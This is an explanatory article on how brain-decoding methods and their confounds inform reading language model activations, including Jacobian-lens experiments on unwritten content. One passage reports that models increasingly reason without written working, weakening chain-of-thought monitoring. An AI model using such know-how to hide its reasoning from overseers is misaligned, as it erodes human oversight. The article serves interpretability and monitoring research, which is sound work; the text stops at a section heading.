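# What decoding imagined and attended content from human brains teaches about reading AI activations

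## What decoding means in a brain and in a language model

In neuroscience, decoding means predicting what a person is seeing, hearing, imagining or attending to from a recording of their brain. A researcher makes recordings for which the content is known, fits a rule that links the recordings to the content, and then tests the rule on new recordings. Some of the first studies to do this with brain scans appeared in the early 2000s. Around 2016, several machine-learning groups applied the idea to artificial neural networks and called the fitted rule a probe. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021) trace probing back to decoding in neuroscience in *Probing artificial neural networks*.

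Researchers in both fields often want to read content that doesn't show in behavior or output. A person can picture a house with closed eyes, and a language model can work out an intermediate result without printing it. Researchers use decoders to look for such content in brain activity or model activations, but a decoder can score well by picking up other information. Neuroscientists have two decades of experience with the ways this happens.

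### What the instruments record

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures neural activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. Active neurons use more oxygen, and nearby vessels respond by delivering more than the neurons consume. According to Koc, Rakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations of Task-Based and Resting-State Functional Magnetic Resonance*, blood flow rises by 30 to 50 per cent and oxygen use by 10 to 15 per cent. The surplus of oxygenated blood alters the local magnetic field, which changes the scanner's signal. This change is typically only 0.6 to 0.8 per cent of the baseline signal and peaks four to six seconds after the neural activity. Head movements and heartbeats disturb the signal, as does breathing, because carbon dioxide widens blood vessels across the whole brain and can mimic the effect of a task.

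The scanner divides the brain into voxels, volume elements usually several millimetres across, according to *Magnetic Resonance Imaging to Visualize Stroke and Characterize Stroke Recovery*. A voxel's signal therefore pools the activity of a great many neurons. It also follows the input a region receives more closely than the spikes the region sends out.

Intracranial recording is faster and more local, with a time resolution of milliseconds. Surgeons implant electrodes in people with drug-resistant epilepsy to find where the seizures start, and some of these patients take part in experiments while the electrodes are in place. Grids and strips lie on the surface of the cortex, and depth electrodes go into the tissue. Both kinds record the summed activity of neurons across several cubic millimetres, though microwires at an electrode's tip can pick out single cells, as *Neural correlates of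 perceptual consciousness from within* explains. Coverage is sparse. *The Potential of Stereotactic-EEG for Brain-Computer Interfaces* reports that a typical depth implant has 5 to 15 shafts with 8 to 18 contacts each, which gives roughly 40 to 270 recording sites for an entire brain. Surgeons choose the sites for medical reasons. Samples are also small. *Electrocorticography of Spatial Shifting and Attentional Selection in Human Superior Parietal Cortex*, a study of attention, rests on one patient, whose cortex may not have been healthy at the recording site.

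### What a transformer's activations are

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token, which is a word or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 48 layers and vectors of 1,600 numbers.

Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings information into a token's vector from the vectors of earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part then processes each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes a change and adds it:

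h(next layer) = h(this layer) + attention output + feed-forward output

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream because every layer reads from it and adds to it. The activation at a given layer and token position is the list of numbers in the vector at that point. The model uses the last layer's vector at the latest token to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software then picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats the procedure. A reader of the output sees only the tokens, but a researcher with access to the model can copy all the activations. For a 100-token passage in GPT-2 XL, that is 48 layers × 100 tokens × 1,600 numbers per vector, or about 7.7 million numbers.

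### A linear decoder, worked by hand

Whether the numbers come from voxels or from a layer, the simplest decoder gives each number a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₚxₚ + b

A positive result means one category and a negative result the other. *Decoding Multiple Sound Categories in the Human Temporal Cortex* describes the same rule for fMRI, with one weight per voxel. The researcher fits the weights on a training set of trials with known labels, then measures performance on a separate test set.

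Suppose a person in a scanner is cued on each trial to imagine a face or a house. Each trial yields two numbers, the activity of voxels A and B in arbitrary units. The four training trials are (3, 1) and (5, 2) for faces, and (1, 3) and (2, 5) for houses. A simple way to fit a decoder is to subtract the average house pattern, (1.5, 4), from the average face pattern, (4, 1.5), and put the boundary halfway between them. The difference is (2.5, −2.5), which can be rescaled to weights of 1 and −1. The constant is zero, so f = A − B. The rule sorts all four training trials correctly, but this doesn't show that it works on new trials, because it was fitted to those four. Six new trials follow.

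| Test trial | Cue | A | B | f = A − B | Decoder's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | face | 4 | 1 | +3 | face |
| 2 | face | 2 | 1 | +1 | face |
| 3 | face | 2 | 3 | −1 | house |
| 4 | house | 1 | 4 | −3 | house |
| 5 | house | 2 | 4 | −2 | house |
| 6 | house | 4 | 2 | +2 | face |

The decoder gets four of six right, or 67 per cent. Chance level, the score expected from guessing, is one divided by the number of categories when these are equally common, so with two categories it is 50 per cent. But guessing would get at least four out of six right about a third of the time (22 cases in 64), so this score is weak evidence that the decoder works. In real data, the structure of the data or a bias in the labelling can also shift the chance level. *Hearing faces and seeing voices* shuffles the training labels, refits the decoder and measures its accuracy to estimate the actual chance level.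 *Decoding the direction of imagined visual motion*, an fMRI study with four categories, repeated its whole analysis 1,000 times with shuffled labels.

A second common measure is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. The three faces and three houses in the table form nine face-house pairs, and the face scores higher in seven of them, so the AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Unlike accuracy, the AUROC does not depend on where the boundary is. If voxel A had read four units too high throughout the test session, every score would have risen by four and the decoder would have labelled all six trials "face". Accuracy would have dropped to 50 per cent, but the AUROC would have stayed at 0.78. The AUROC is therefore useful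 for testing whether the information is present, but it is a poor guide to how a detector with a fixed alarm threshold will behave.

The same procedure works on a language model almost unchanged. In *Decoding Probing*, He, Chen and colleagues (2024) treated the model as the "brain". They fed GPT-2 XL pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not ("The cats annoy Tim", "The cats annoys Tim"). They then took the last token's activation from every layer and fitted a logistic regression, a linear decoder that outputs a probability, to tell the two apart. They used 67 tasks with 1,000 pairs each. Decoding improved through roughly the first third of the layers and then declined slightly.

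Their most instructive result came from a control in which they ran the same decoder on GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors, averaged over each sentence to remove word order. These averages had F1 scores above 0.9 on 26 of the 67 tasks. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The words alone were nearly enough to solve those tasks, so a high score on GPT-2 XL's activations would have been little evidence that the activations encode grammar. He and colleagues left those tasks out of the layer-by-layer analysis.

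### Content without an outside trace

Three kinds of mental content will come up repeatedly. Mental imagery is a sensory-like experience of something the person is not perceiving. Covert attention means attending to one thing among several without moving the eyes or otherwise showing it. Inner speech is words said silently to oneself. In each case the content is internal, and an experimenter has only three kinds of outside evidence for it: the instruction the participant received, the participant's report, and later behaviour that depends on the content.

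All three can go wrong. People forget or ignore instructions, they misreport, and they sometimes reach the right behaviour by another route. These failures affect the scoring as well as the theory, because the second column of the table above lists cues, not observations of what went on in the person's head. If the participant's mind wandered from the face to a house on trial 3, the decoder's correct answer was scored as an error because the label was wrong.

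The counterpart in a language model is content that the activations represent but the text does not contain. The outside evidence for it is similar: an instruction in the prompt, the model's own account, or a later answer that the model probably could not have reached without that content. Researchers look for such content with linear probes, the Jacobian lens, and verbalizers. The Jacobian lens lists the words that an activation makes a model more likely to say. Verbalizers are language models that describe another model's activations in prose.

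This now matters in practice because developers oversee AI agents partly by reading their written reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that make this oversight possible are weakening. According to an account of the institute's tests by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, with no written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. Wang, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that unwritten reasoning improves as the underlying model gets better at predicting text, so they expect written reasoning to become less informative as models grow.

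### What earlier comparisons argued

Ivanova and colleagues wrote for machine-learning researchers who were then debating what a successful probe shows. They argued that this depends on what the researcher wants to know, and that the researcher should make two choices in advance based on that goal.

A decoder predicts content from activations, while an encoder predicts activations from content. A decoder can succeed on a feature that explains little of the activity, and an encoder measures how much the feature explains. If both phonetic and syntactic features can be decoded from a layer, but the phonetic ones explain far more of its variance, the layer is closer to a phonetic processor than a syntactic one.

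The other choice is how complicated a rule to allow the decoder. Neuroscientists use the phrase "decoding from the retina" to warn against allowing too much. Everything that a person recognises by sight passes through the retina, so a sufficiently powerful decoder could identify objects from retinal signals, even though the recognising would be done by the decoder and not the retina. The usual protection is to allow only linear rules, on the argument that the next stage of the brain or network could extract the content in much the same way. Ivanova and colleagues accept this only as a reasonable proxy, since the computations in neurons' dendrites and between a network's layers are largely nonlinear. A linear probe can therefore miss content that the system itself can extract. Researchers also need to intervene on the system to establish that it uses what a probe finds, whether the probe is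 linear or nonlinear.

In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) looked more broadly at the whole effort to explain models by their internal mechanisms. Critics had said the field produced a false sense of understanding. Vilas and colleagues accepted much of this criticism but replied that cognitive neuroscience had already faced the same problem. Researchers had long known which brain circuits speech depends on, but they understood what the parts do only after someone proposed the computational steps. Similarly, evidence that certain middle layers of a language model carry a fact turned out not to mean that editing those layers would change the fact as expected.

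Their most important proposal for decoding is the severe test. We can trust a method if it would probably have shown a hypothesis to be false, had it been false. One way to check this is to try the method on a system whose workings are already known. Neuroscientists can seldom do this, because nobody knows a brain's workings well enough to check the results against them. It is feasible with artificial networks, and *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) applies the idea to neuroscience by treating these networks as a place to test neuroscientists' own tools.

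### Where brains and models differ as objects of measurement

Vilas and colleagues say the two fields differ because brains are opaque while language models are accessible. This difference matters a lot when fitting a decoder. In *Linking artificial and human neural representations of language*, Gauthier and Levy (2019) used scans of 8 adults who had each read 384 sentences, with about 200,000 voxels per scan. With so many more features than trials, a linear rule can fit almost any labelling of the training set, even a random one, so Gauthier and Levy first compressed each scan to 256 numbers. He et al., by contrast, had 2,000 labelled sentences for each task and needed no participants.

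Brain recordings also vary from one presentation of a stimulus to the next, so experimenters average over repetitions. A model that processes the same text twice produces the same activations, apart from rounding. Models are also easier to intervene on. Researchers can stimulate or disrupt human brain tissue only in limited circumstances and fairly imprecisely, but in a model they can replace a single vector at a single layer, rerun the computation and compare the outputs. Exact measurement removes the noise, but it doesn't solve the retina problem, because that is a problem of inference.

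A language model is harder to decode than a brain in one respect, because its input stays available. This follows from the architecture and is not a finding of the papers above. When a person closes their eyes, the image disappears from the retina, so whatever a decoder then finds in the visual cortex has to come from memory or imagination. In a model, attention gives every later token access to every earlier one, so a vector late in the text may carry the word "house" because the model has inferred it, or only because attention has copied it from the first line.

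Unless someone edits them, a language model's activations are a fixed function of the text so far, including the model's own output, whereas a person's thoughts can wander while they look at the same page. A powerful enough decoder could therefore recover from the text alone anything that it recovers from the activations, so a researcher who claims to have read a model's unwritten content has to rule out that the probe was decoding the prompt.

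## Decoding imagined content when the stimulus is absent

Brain researchers face a simpler version of the same problem. If a decoder reads "house" from the visual cortex of a person looking at a house, it may have read only the picture. The stimulus-presence confound is the error of concluding that a decoder has read a thought when it has read the picture, sound or text that the experimenter presented. Taking the picture away and asking people to imagine it is not quite enough to solve the problem.

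Because the fMRI response is delayed, a scan taken while someone imagines a house can still contain the response to a house they saw just before. The cue used to tell participants what to imagine is a subtler problem. Suppose they hear the word "face" on half the trials and "house" on the rest. The words differ in sound and meaning, so they produce different brain activity whether or not anyone pictures anything. A decoder fitted to those trials could score well by telling the two words apart.

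### Showing both pictures and cueing one later

In *Decoding reveals the contents of visual working memory in early visual areas*, Harrison and Tong (2009) dealt with both problems by showing the same pictures on every trial. Six participants saw two gratings (patches of parallel stripes) one after the other, one tilted at about 25 degrees and the other at about 115. A digit then indicated whether to remember the first or the second, and participants held that grating in mind for 11 seconds before comparing it with a test grating. Because the order varied, the digit 1 meant 25 degrees on some trials and 115 degrees on others.

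A linear decoder picked the remembered orientation more than 80 per cent of the time, against a chance level of 50, using activity in areas V1 to V4, the first stages of visual processing in the cortex. Neither the pictures nor the digit can explain this alone. The order of the pictures and the digit together do determine the answer, but if their traces simply add up in the recording, a linear decoder that combined them could get at most three of the four combinations right, or 75 per cent, and only with clean traces of both.

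When the cue comes after the pictures, the timing of decoding is also informative. *Differential temporal dynamics during visual imagery and perception* (2018) used magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head with millisecond precision. When participants looked at pictures of faces and houses, the decoder could distinguish the two categories 73 milliseconds after a picture appeared. When participants imagined the pictures, this took 540 milliseconds from the cue, and accuracy peaked at about 60 per cent, compared with about 90 per cent for seen pictures. A decoder relying on the cue's appearance would probably have distinguished them much sooner, since the visual system registers pictures so quickly. Accuracy near 60 per cent can reflect real decoding of imagery, but small confounds can also produce it.

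Ragni, Tucciarelli and colleagues (2020), in *Decoding stimulus identity in occipital, parietal and inferotemporal cortices during visual mental imagery*, extended the approach to letters, simple shapes and objects. Each block opened with two items from one category, one on the left of the screen and one on the right, followed by scrambled images to prevent afterimages. On each trial a voice then said "left" or "right", and the participant imagined that item in the centre of the screen for seven seconds. The items swapped sides between runs, so "left" did not always refer to the same item. Participants finished all the imagery runs before the viewing runs, so that repeated viewing would not influence what they imagined.

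To check that participants imagined the item they were told to, Ragni and colleagues flashed a black dot after the seven seconds and asked whether it fell inside or outside the outline of the imagined item. They excluded five of the 29 participants for doing poorly on this task and three more for artefacts in their scans. In the remaining 21, the decoder could tell apart imagined items of the same category in V1, V2, and parietal, inferotemporal and prefrontal areas. Comparing items between categories would have been less safe because each block opened with pictures from a single category, so a decoder that separated letters from objects might have picked up what the participant had just seen rather than what they were imagining.

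### Imagining an orientation that was not on the screen

In all of these experiments, the participants had seen the item shortly before they held it in mind. The decoder might therefore have read a sensory trace that attention maintained, which is closer to memory than to making up an image. Albers, Kok and colleagues (2013), in *Shared Representations for Working Memory and Mental Imagery in Early Visual Cortex*, avoided this problem by having participants mentally rotate a remembered grating, so that they imagined an orientation they had not seen on that trial.

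For example, if such a design uses gratings at 15, 75 and 135 degrees, a turn of 60 degrees takes 15 to 75. A turn of 120 degrees in the same direction takes 135 to 255, which is equivalent to 75 because a grating looks the same after half a turn. So the same imagined orientation can follow from different pictures and instructions, and the same picture can lead to different imagined orientations.

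A leftover trace of the picture can lower or raise a decoder's score, depending on how the researcher trained the decoder. Suppose each trial shows a grating at 15, 75 or 135 degrees, and the participant imagines it rotated to one of the other two orientations. A decoder trained on trials in which people simply looked at gratings will read the trace as the orientation shown, which is always wrong, so the trace lowers the score. A decoder trained on the rotation trials themselves can learn to rule out the orientation shown. If the trace is of 15 degrees, the decoder can guess between 75 and 135 and be right 50 per cent of the time, where chance is 33. According to Ragni and colleagues, the orientations that Albers's participants imagined were decodable in V1 even though the overall signal there was low, and decoding also carried over between seen and imagined gratings. That carry-over matters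 because a decoder trained on seen gratings can't have learned to rule out the orientation shown.

### Imagined objects and the disagreement about V1

Gratings are convenient because their orientations are easy to vary, but people rarely imagine them in everyday life. *Reading the mind's eye* (Reddy, Tsuchiya and Serre, 2010) used food, tools, faces and buildings, which participants either saw or imagined. A decoder could reliably identify the imagined category from activity in ventral-temporal cortex, a region on the underside of the brain that responds to kinds of objects. *Disentangling visual imagery and perception of real-world objects* (Lee, Kravitz and Baker, 2012) used a harder task, with ten individual objects that differed widely in shape, colour and orientation. According to Ragni and colleagues, the imagined object was decodable in V2, V3, V4 and two object-selective regions further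 along the visual pathway, but not in V1.

Results for simpler shapes fall in between. *Multivariate cross-classification* (2015), a review of studies that train a decoder in one condition and test it in another, describes an experiment by Stokes and colleagues in which people saw or imagined the letters X and O. A decoder trained on seen letters could tell the imagined ones apart in the lateral occipital complex, an object-selective region. Ragni and colleagues note that in V1 the letters could be decoded only at a more lenient statistical threshold. A follow-up by Stokes's group showed that activity patterns for imagined letters also matched those for letters seen at several other places in the visual field, so the shared pattern reflected the shape and not just its position.

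So imagined gratings could be decoded from V1, but imagined letters barely could in one study and imagined objects could not in another, while Ragni's study decoded both letters and objects. *Modality-agnostic decoding of vision and language from fMRI* (2026) suggests that the tasks explain the difference, since early visual cortex may become involved only when people need to imagine fine detail. Ragni's results fit that explanation, because it is hard to judge whether a dot falls inside an outline without imagining the outline fairly exactly. This is still a conjecture, because the studies also differ in stimuli, statistics and number of participants. A failure to decode imagined content from one region during one task is weak evidence that a person was imagining nothing.

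### Reading an activation with the Jacobian lens

A researcher can tell a language model what to think about only through the prompt, which remains available to the model as it writes. The closest equivalent to an absent stimulus is a stretch of text in which the model writes about something else. If a model told to think about "orange" represents it in its activations while copying a sentence about a painting, the representation did not come from that sentence, although it may have come from the prompt.

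Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ran tests of this kind at Anthropic with a decoder they call the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities, in this case how much a slight increase in each number in an earlier layer's vector would change each number in the final layer's vector. For GPT-2 XL, the table for one layer would have 1,600 × 1,600 entries, or about 2.6 million.

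The sensitivities depend on the text, so Gurnee and colleagues averaged them over a thousand ordinary text samples of 128 tokens each. The average also runs over token positions, and it includes the effect of an activation on later tokens as well as on its own:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over samples, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

In this formula h(ℓ, t) is the activation at layer ℓ and position t, and h(final, t′) is the final layer's vector at the same position or a later one. To read an activation, the researcher multiplies it by this matrix and then applies the model's own last step, which turns a final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

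lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ · h_ℓ))

The function norm rescales the vector, W_U holds one row of weights per token, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. Sorting these numbers gives a list of the words that the activation tends to make the model output, on average across contexts.

A toy example shows why the averaging matters. Suppose an activation has two numbers, (2, 1), and the model's final layer uses the first to score "orange" and the second to score "wall". In one context, the later layers leave the first number unchanged and multiply the second by 3, giving (2, 3), so "wall" wins. In another, they leave the first unchanged and multiply the second by −3, giving (2, −3). The average multiplier for the second number is zero, so the lens computes (2, 0) and ranks "orange" first. The second number affected the output in opposite ways in the two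 contexts, so it was not a general tendency to output "wall".

Researchers don't train the J-lens on labelled thoughts, and this is its most useful property for dealing with the confounds in this section. A probe fitted to activations from "think of citrus" and "think of tools" prompts could learn any difference between the prompts, just as a brain decoder can learn the difference between two spoken cues. The J-lens can't learn such differences from the test because researchers compute it once, from unrelated text, before the experiment. It could still pick up traces of the prompt itself.

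The lens lists single tokens, so a concept such as "blackmail" shows up only as the fragment "black". Its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few it just predicts the next token. It also approximates everything the later layers do with one linear step. Still, Gurnee and colleagues found it better at revealing known intermediate steps than the tuned lens, an older method that researchers train to match the model's output. When the model answers "red" to a question that has Mars as an intermediate step, the tuned lens shows "red" from an early layer onward and mostly misses Mars. A decoder trained to predict the model's output tends to show that output, so it is not much help in finding content that the model represents but doesn't output.

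### Copying a sentence while thinking of something else

In the simplest test, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". They decoded the activations at "ook", the middle piece of "crookedly", into a ranked list of words at each layer. The top word was "orange" over a range of layers, and "lemon" appeared in some of the lists. Other layers gave "fruit", "imagine" and "thinking", which describe the side task more than its content. In the last layers, the lists switched to "edly", the next piece of the word the model was copying.

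The model was next told to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence. At the same token, the readout went from "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers to "nine", the intermediate value, and then "seven", the answer, while the model was writing about a painting. The logit lens, a simpler method that applies the model's final step directly to an earlier layer, also showed "nine" and then "seven", so the result does not depend on the averaging in the J-lens.

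In a third test, the model silently counted the characters in each line of a passage as it read. At the end of a line of 40 characters, the readout moved from "lines" and "length" to "forty", with 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty" close by. This case differs because line length is a property of the text in front of the model. Gurnee and colleagues mention it as an example of the low-level bookkeeping that language models do anyway, so a probe that recovered it would be weak evidence that the model was counting on request. The number's appearance among the words the model was disposed to say is more informative, but the results were uneven. For Claude Opus 4.5, between 14 and 56 per cent of the top-ranked numbers matched the true length, depending on how the researchers worded the request.

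Gurnee and colleagues repeated all three tests over many trials and several models. For the first two, they counted a trial as a success if the target word reached the top of the list at any layer and any token position. This rule is generous, because they read 25 layers and the sentence about the painting has about ten tokens, so a target would have about 250 chances to reach the top. When the model was instructed to think about the target, the word reached the top on a substantial fraction of trials, and more often in larger models. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, by an outside reader, reports a successful replication of the paper's core claims on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B.

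### What the control prompts contained

Because each trial offers so many chances for a hit, the results depend heavily on the controls. When the prompt gave no instruction about the target, the success rate was close to zero, so the generous scoring rule does not produce hits on its own. Telling the model to ignore the target gave a much lower rate than telling it to concentrate on the target, but the rate was still above zero.

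An appendix to the paper separates the effect of the instruction to concentrate on a concept from the effect of merely having that concept in the prompt. This complicates the conclusion that the instruction put the concept into the model's activations. The appendix compares four kinds of prompt, each in five to eight wordings. The "focus" prompts instructed the model to concentrate on X while writing. The "mention" prompts named X but gave no instruction about it. The "ignore" prompts described X as irrelevant to the task, and the "don't think" prompts contained the instruction "whatever you do, do not think about X".

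For categories and arithmetic, mentioning the target was enough to bring it to the top on most trials, and an instruction to focus added only a little. The rate for the no-instruction prompts was near zero, so they almost certainly didn't name the target. The large difference between "focus" and "no instruction" therefore comes mostly from whether the prompt contains the concept. This is the same cue confound that arises in brain studies when the cue is the spoken word "face".

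The better evidence for control comes from the "ignore" prompts. They name the concept just as the "mention" prompts do, but the concept reached the top of the list far less often in every model. Priming by the name can't explain that drop. "Don't think" prompts barely lowered the rate compared with a mention. Gurnee and colleagues liken this to the "white bear" effect in people, in which trying to suppress a thought makes it more frequent than it would be with no instruction. The comparison is loose, because the mention is enough to explain the result, and there is no sign that the prohibition itself made the concept appear more often.

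An earlier Anthropic study, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), measured the same thing in another way. Models wrote a given sentence after being told either to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", or not to think about it. The study compared the activations on that sentence with a vector for the word, which gave a degree of similarity rather than a list of words. The similarity was above baseline under both instructions and higher when the model was told to think about the word. All the models tested showed this pattern, from Claude Haiku 3 to Claude Opus 4.1. It also appeared when the prompt offered a reward for thinking about the word instead of asking for it directly.

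Both instructions contain the word "aquariums", so the difference in similarity between them is fair evidence that the model responds to what it is told to do with the word. Without a control prompt that only mentions aquariums, we can't tell whether the raised similarity under "don't think about" comes from a failed attempt at suppression or from ordinary priming. The reward version has the same problem, because the offer of a reward also contains the word.

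In a further experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a piece of JavaScript and told it to imagine that the code was in Python. The word "python" rose in the J-lens readout, but the output of a separate probe, trained to tell real Python from other code and with its overlap with the J-lens removed, barely changed. Across four such properties, with 24 texts for each, instructions to imagine the property moved this kind of probe by no more than about one standard deviation, whereas texts that really had the property moved it by three to six. So the model did not start processing the JavaScript as if it were Python. The rise of "python" in the readout is harder to interpret, because the instruction contains the word and a mention alone might have had much the same effect.

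Harrison and Tong's design could easily be adapted to control for this, though that is an extrapolation from their work and the Anthropic papers did not try it. The prompt would name two concepts, such as oranges and hammers, and then tell the model to concentrate on the second one while it copies the sentence. Reversing the order of the concepts on half the trials would keep "second" from always referring to the same one. If the chosen concept were still represented more strongly in the activations, the mention alone could not explain it, because the prompt mentions both concepts.

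### Why a computed answer is stronger evidence

"Seven" does not appear in "3² − 2", so attention cannot have copied it from the prompt. The model had to produce it, either by calculating or by recalling that the expression equals seven. The lens could not have produced the answer, because the lens was computed from unrelated text and applies the same linear map for every task. The answer resembles a rotated grating, which the participant also has to produce from a picture and an instruction. This parallel is an inference from the two designs, and neither paper draws it.

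"Orange" is an intermediate case. The prompt said "citrus fruits", so the model had to get from the category to an example, but "orange" appears with "citrus" so often that an association between the words would be enough. Letting the model choose the item also leaves the result ambiguous. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" appeared in the readout just before the model wrote "Soccer". The prompt hadn't mentioned soccer, but at that position the lens could have been picking up only the next word.

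Computed answers also behave differently from named concepts when the model has to handle two things at once. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues had the model copy a sentence while concentrating either on two concepts or on one concept and a calculation. At tokens where one of two concepts was in the top ten, the other was there too 46 per cent of the time, close to the 53 per cent they got by pairing readouts from separate prompts. For a concept and a computed answer, the figure was 9 per cent, against 29 per cent for the matching comparison. The answer reached the top five somewhere in the response on 95 per cent of trials when the model had only the calculation to do, but on 72 per cent when it also had to concentrate on a concept. If "seven" were only an echo of the prompt, it is not obvious why it would displace other content in this way.

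The right answer could still appear in the readout only because a prompt about arithmetic makes small numbers in general more likely, and a scoring rule that accepts any layer and any position gives each of them many chances to appear. Rearranging the same digits tests for this, which a baseline with no arithmetic does not. The expression 2³ − 2 uses the same numbers and signs as 3² − 2 but equals six instead of seven, while 2² + 3 also uses one 3 and two 2s and equals seven. If the readout follows the answer through such changes, a general bias towards small numbers cannot explain it. The three orientations served the same purpose in the rotation design, where different pictures led to the same imagined grating.

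Decoding a computed answer is enough to show that the activations contain something the text does not, but the model may not have been holding the number in mind on purpose. It may have worked out the sum as soon as it read the expression, with attention carrying the result forward. Claims about control therefore need the comparison between "focus", "mention" and "ignore".

### The conditions to run

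A tester can cover all of this with one target word and one sentence to copy. The prompts below all use "seven", so the rates are directly comparable.

| Condition | Example of the prompt | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Concentrate on the number seven while you copy the sentence. | Gives the highest rate one would expect for a named target |
| Merely mentioned | My bus this morning was number seven. Copy the sentence. | Measures how much the word alone contributes |
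| Told to ignore | The number seven is irrelevant to this task. Copy the sentence. | Tests whether the model can keep the target below the level of a mention |
| Absent | Copy the sentence. | Measures how often the target appears by accident |
| Computed but never named | Work out 3² − 2 in your head while you copy the sentence. | Tests for content that the prompt does not contain |

The effect of the instruction is the gap between the instructed and mentioned prompts, not the gap between either of them and the absent prompt. For the computed condition, the tester should use an expression such as 2³ − 2 as the comparison and score how often "seven" wrongly appears. Each condition needs several wordings, given how much the line-counting results varied with the phrasing. The tester should fix the layers, the token positions and the rule for a hit before looking at any readouts.

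## Holding the input fixed and changing what is attended to

Another way to rule out the stimulus-presence confound is to show the same stimulus in every condition and change only the task. Suppose a person sees a face and a house superimposed on every trial, and attends to the face on half the trials and to the house on the rest. A decoder that picks up only the picture can't distinguish the two kinds of trial, so it scores 50 per cent. If a decoder does better, something other than the picture must differ between the conditions.

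When the input is fixed, differences in brain activity between conditions could come from attention, but also from the cue that tells the participant what to attend to, eye position, or preparation for a particular answer. Researchers usually control for the cue by fitting the decoder to trials with a single item and then testing it on the combined items. The single-item trials give the participant nothing to choose between, so the decoder can't learn the cue from them.

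A toy example shows why the design is sensitive. Suppose a grating tilted at 45 degrees produces the pattern (4, 1) in voxels A and B, and one tilted at 135 degrees produces (1, 4). The rule f = A − B gives +3 for 45 degrees and −3 for 135. With both gratings on the screen, the pattern is (3, 3), so f is zero, which is on the decision boundary. If attending to the 45-degree grating raises A by 0.5 and lowers B by 0.5, f becomes +1 and the decoder's output is 45 degrees. Because the balanced stimulus puts f on the boundary, a small effect of attention can determine the output, but so can any other small difference between the conditions.

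### Which grating and which speaker

Kamitani and Tong (2005), in *Decoding the visual and subjective contents of the human brain*, fitted a linear decoder to fMRI scans of four people looking at single gratings, with stripes tilted at 45 or 135 degrees. In separate runs, the participants saw both gratings at once, as a plaid. For 16 seconds at a time, they watched one set of stripes for small changes in thickness and ignored changes in the other. The colour of a central dot, red or green, indicated which set to watch, and Kamitani and Tong reversed the meaning of the colours halfway through.

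The decoder used 800 voxels from V1 to V4 and picked the attended orientation on nearly 80 per cent of trials, where chance was 50 per cent. The effect appeared in both V1 and V2 in all four participants. Participants judged the thickness correctly 79 per cent of the time, where chance was also 50 per cent, so the task was probably too hard to do while watching both gratings.

Eye movements, rather than attention, might have explained the decoding. When the eyes move at right angles to a set of stripes, the stripes sweep across the retina, which could strengthen the brain's response to them. In a control experiment, Kamitani and Tong had the participant attend to different orientations on the left and right of a split display. An eye movement shifts the whole visual field in one direction, so it could favour only one of the two orientations. The decoder recovered both, each from the hemisphere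 opposite its side of the display.

The same method works for sound. In *Selective cortical representation of attended speaker in multi-talker speech perception*, Mesgarani and Chang (2012) recorded from electrode grids on the temporal lobes of three epilepsy patients while a man and a woman spoke at once from a single loudspeaker. Each voice said a sentence such as "ready tiger go to red two now", where "tiger" is a call sign. The patient had to report the colour and number given by the speaker who used the target call sign. The target call sign changed after each block, so the patients heard the same 28 mixtures both with the man as the target and with the woman as the target.

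Mesgarani and Chang trained their classifiers only on sentences that patients had heard from one speaker at a time. This avoids the leakage between training and test recordings that can inflate results in EEG studies of auditory attention. When patients answered correctly, the classifiers identified the attended speaker 93.0 per cent of the time, the colour that speaker named 77.2 per cent of the time and the number 80.2 per cent of the time. Chance was 50 per cent for all three, because the classifiers chose between the two options in the mixture.

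When patients answered incorrectly, the classifiers identified the target's colour and number only about 30 per cent of the time, so they usually chose the other speaker's words. On 8.6 per cent of trials, patients reported exactly what the wrong speaker had said, and on those trials the classifier identified the target speaker only 27.3 per cent of the time. The classifier followed the voice that the patient was apparently listening to, whereas one that had picked up a trace of the instruction would have kept choosing the target. The errors therefore also help with the problem that an instruction is an unreliable label for what someone is thinking.

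On correct trials the call sign could be decoded only at chance (48.0 per cent), as one would expect, since patients had to follow both voices until they heard it. On error trials the activity was already biased towards the wrong speaker during the call sign, which suggests that patients had chosen a voice too soon. Even on correct trials, the sound that Mesgarani and Chang reconstructed from the recordings contained a weak trace of the ignored speaker, so attention did not remove that voice completely.

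### Patients who steer a picture

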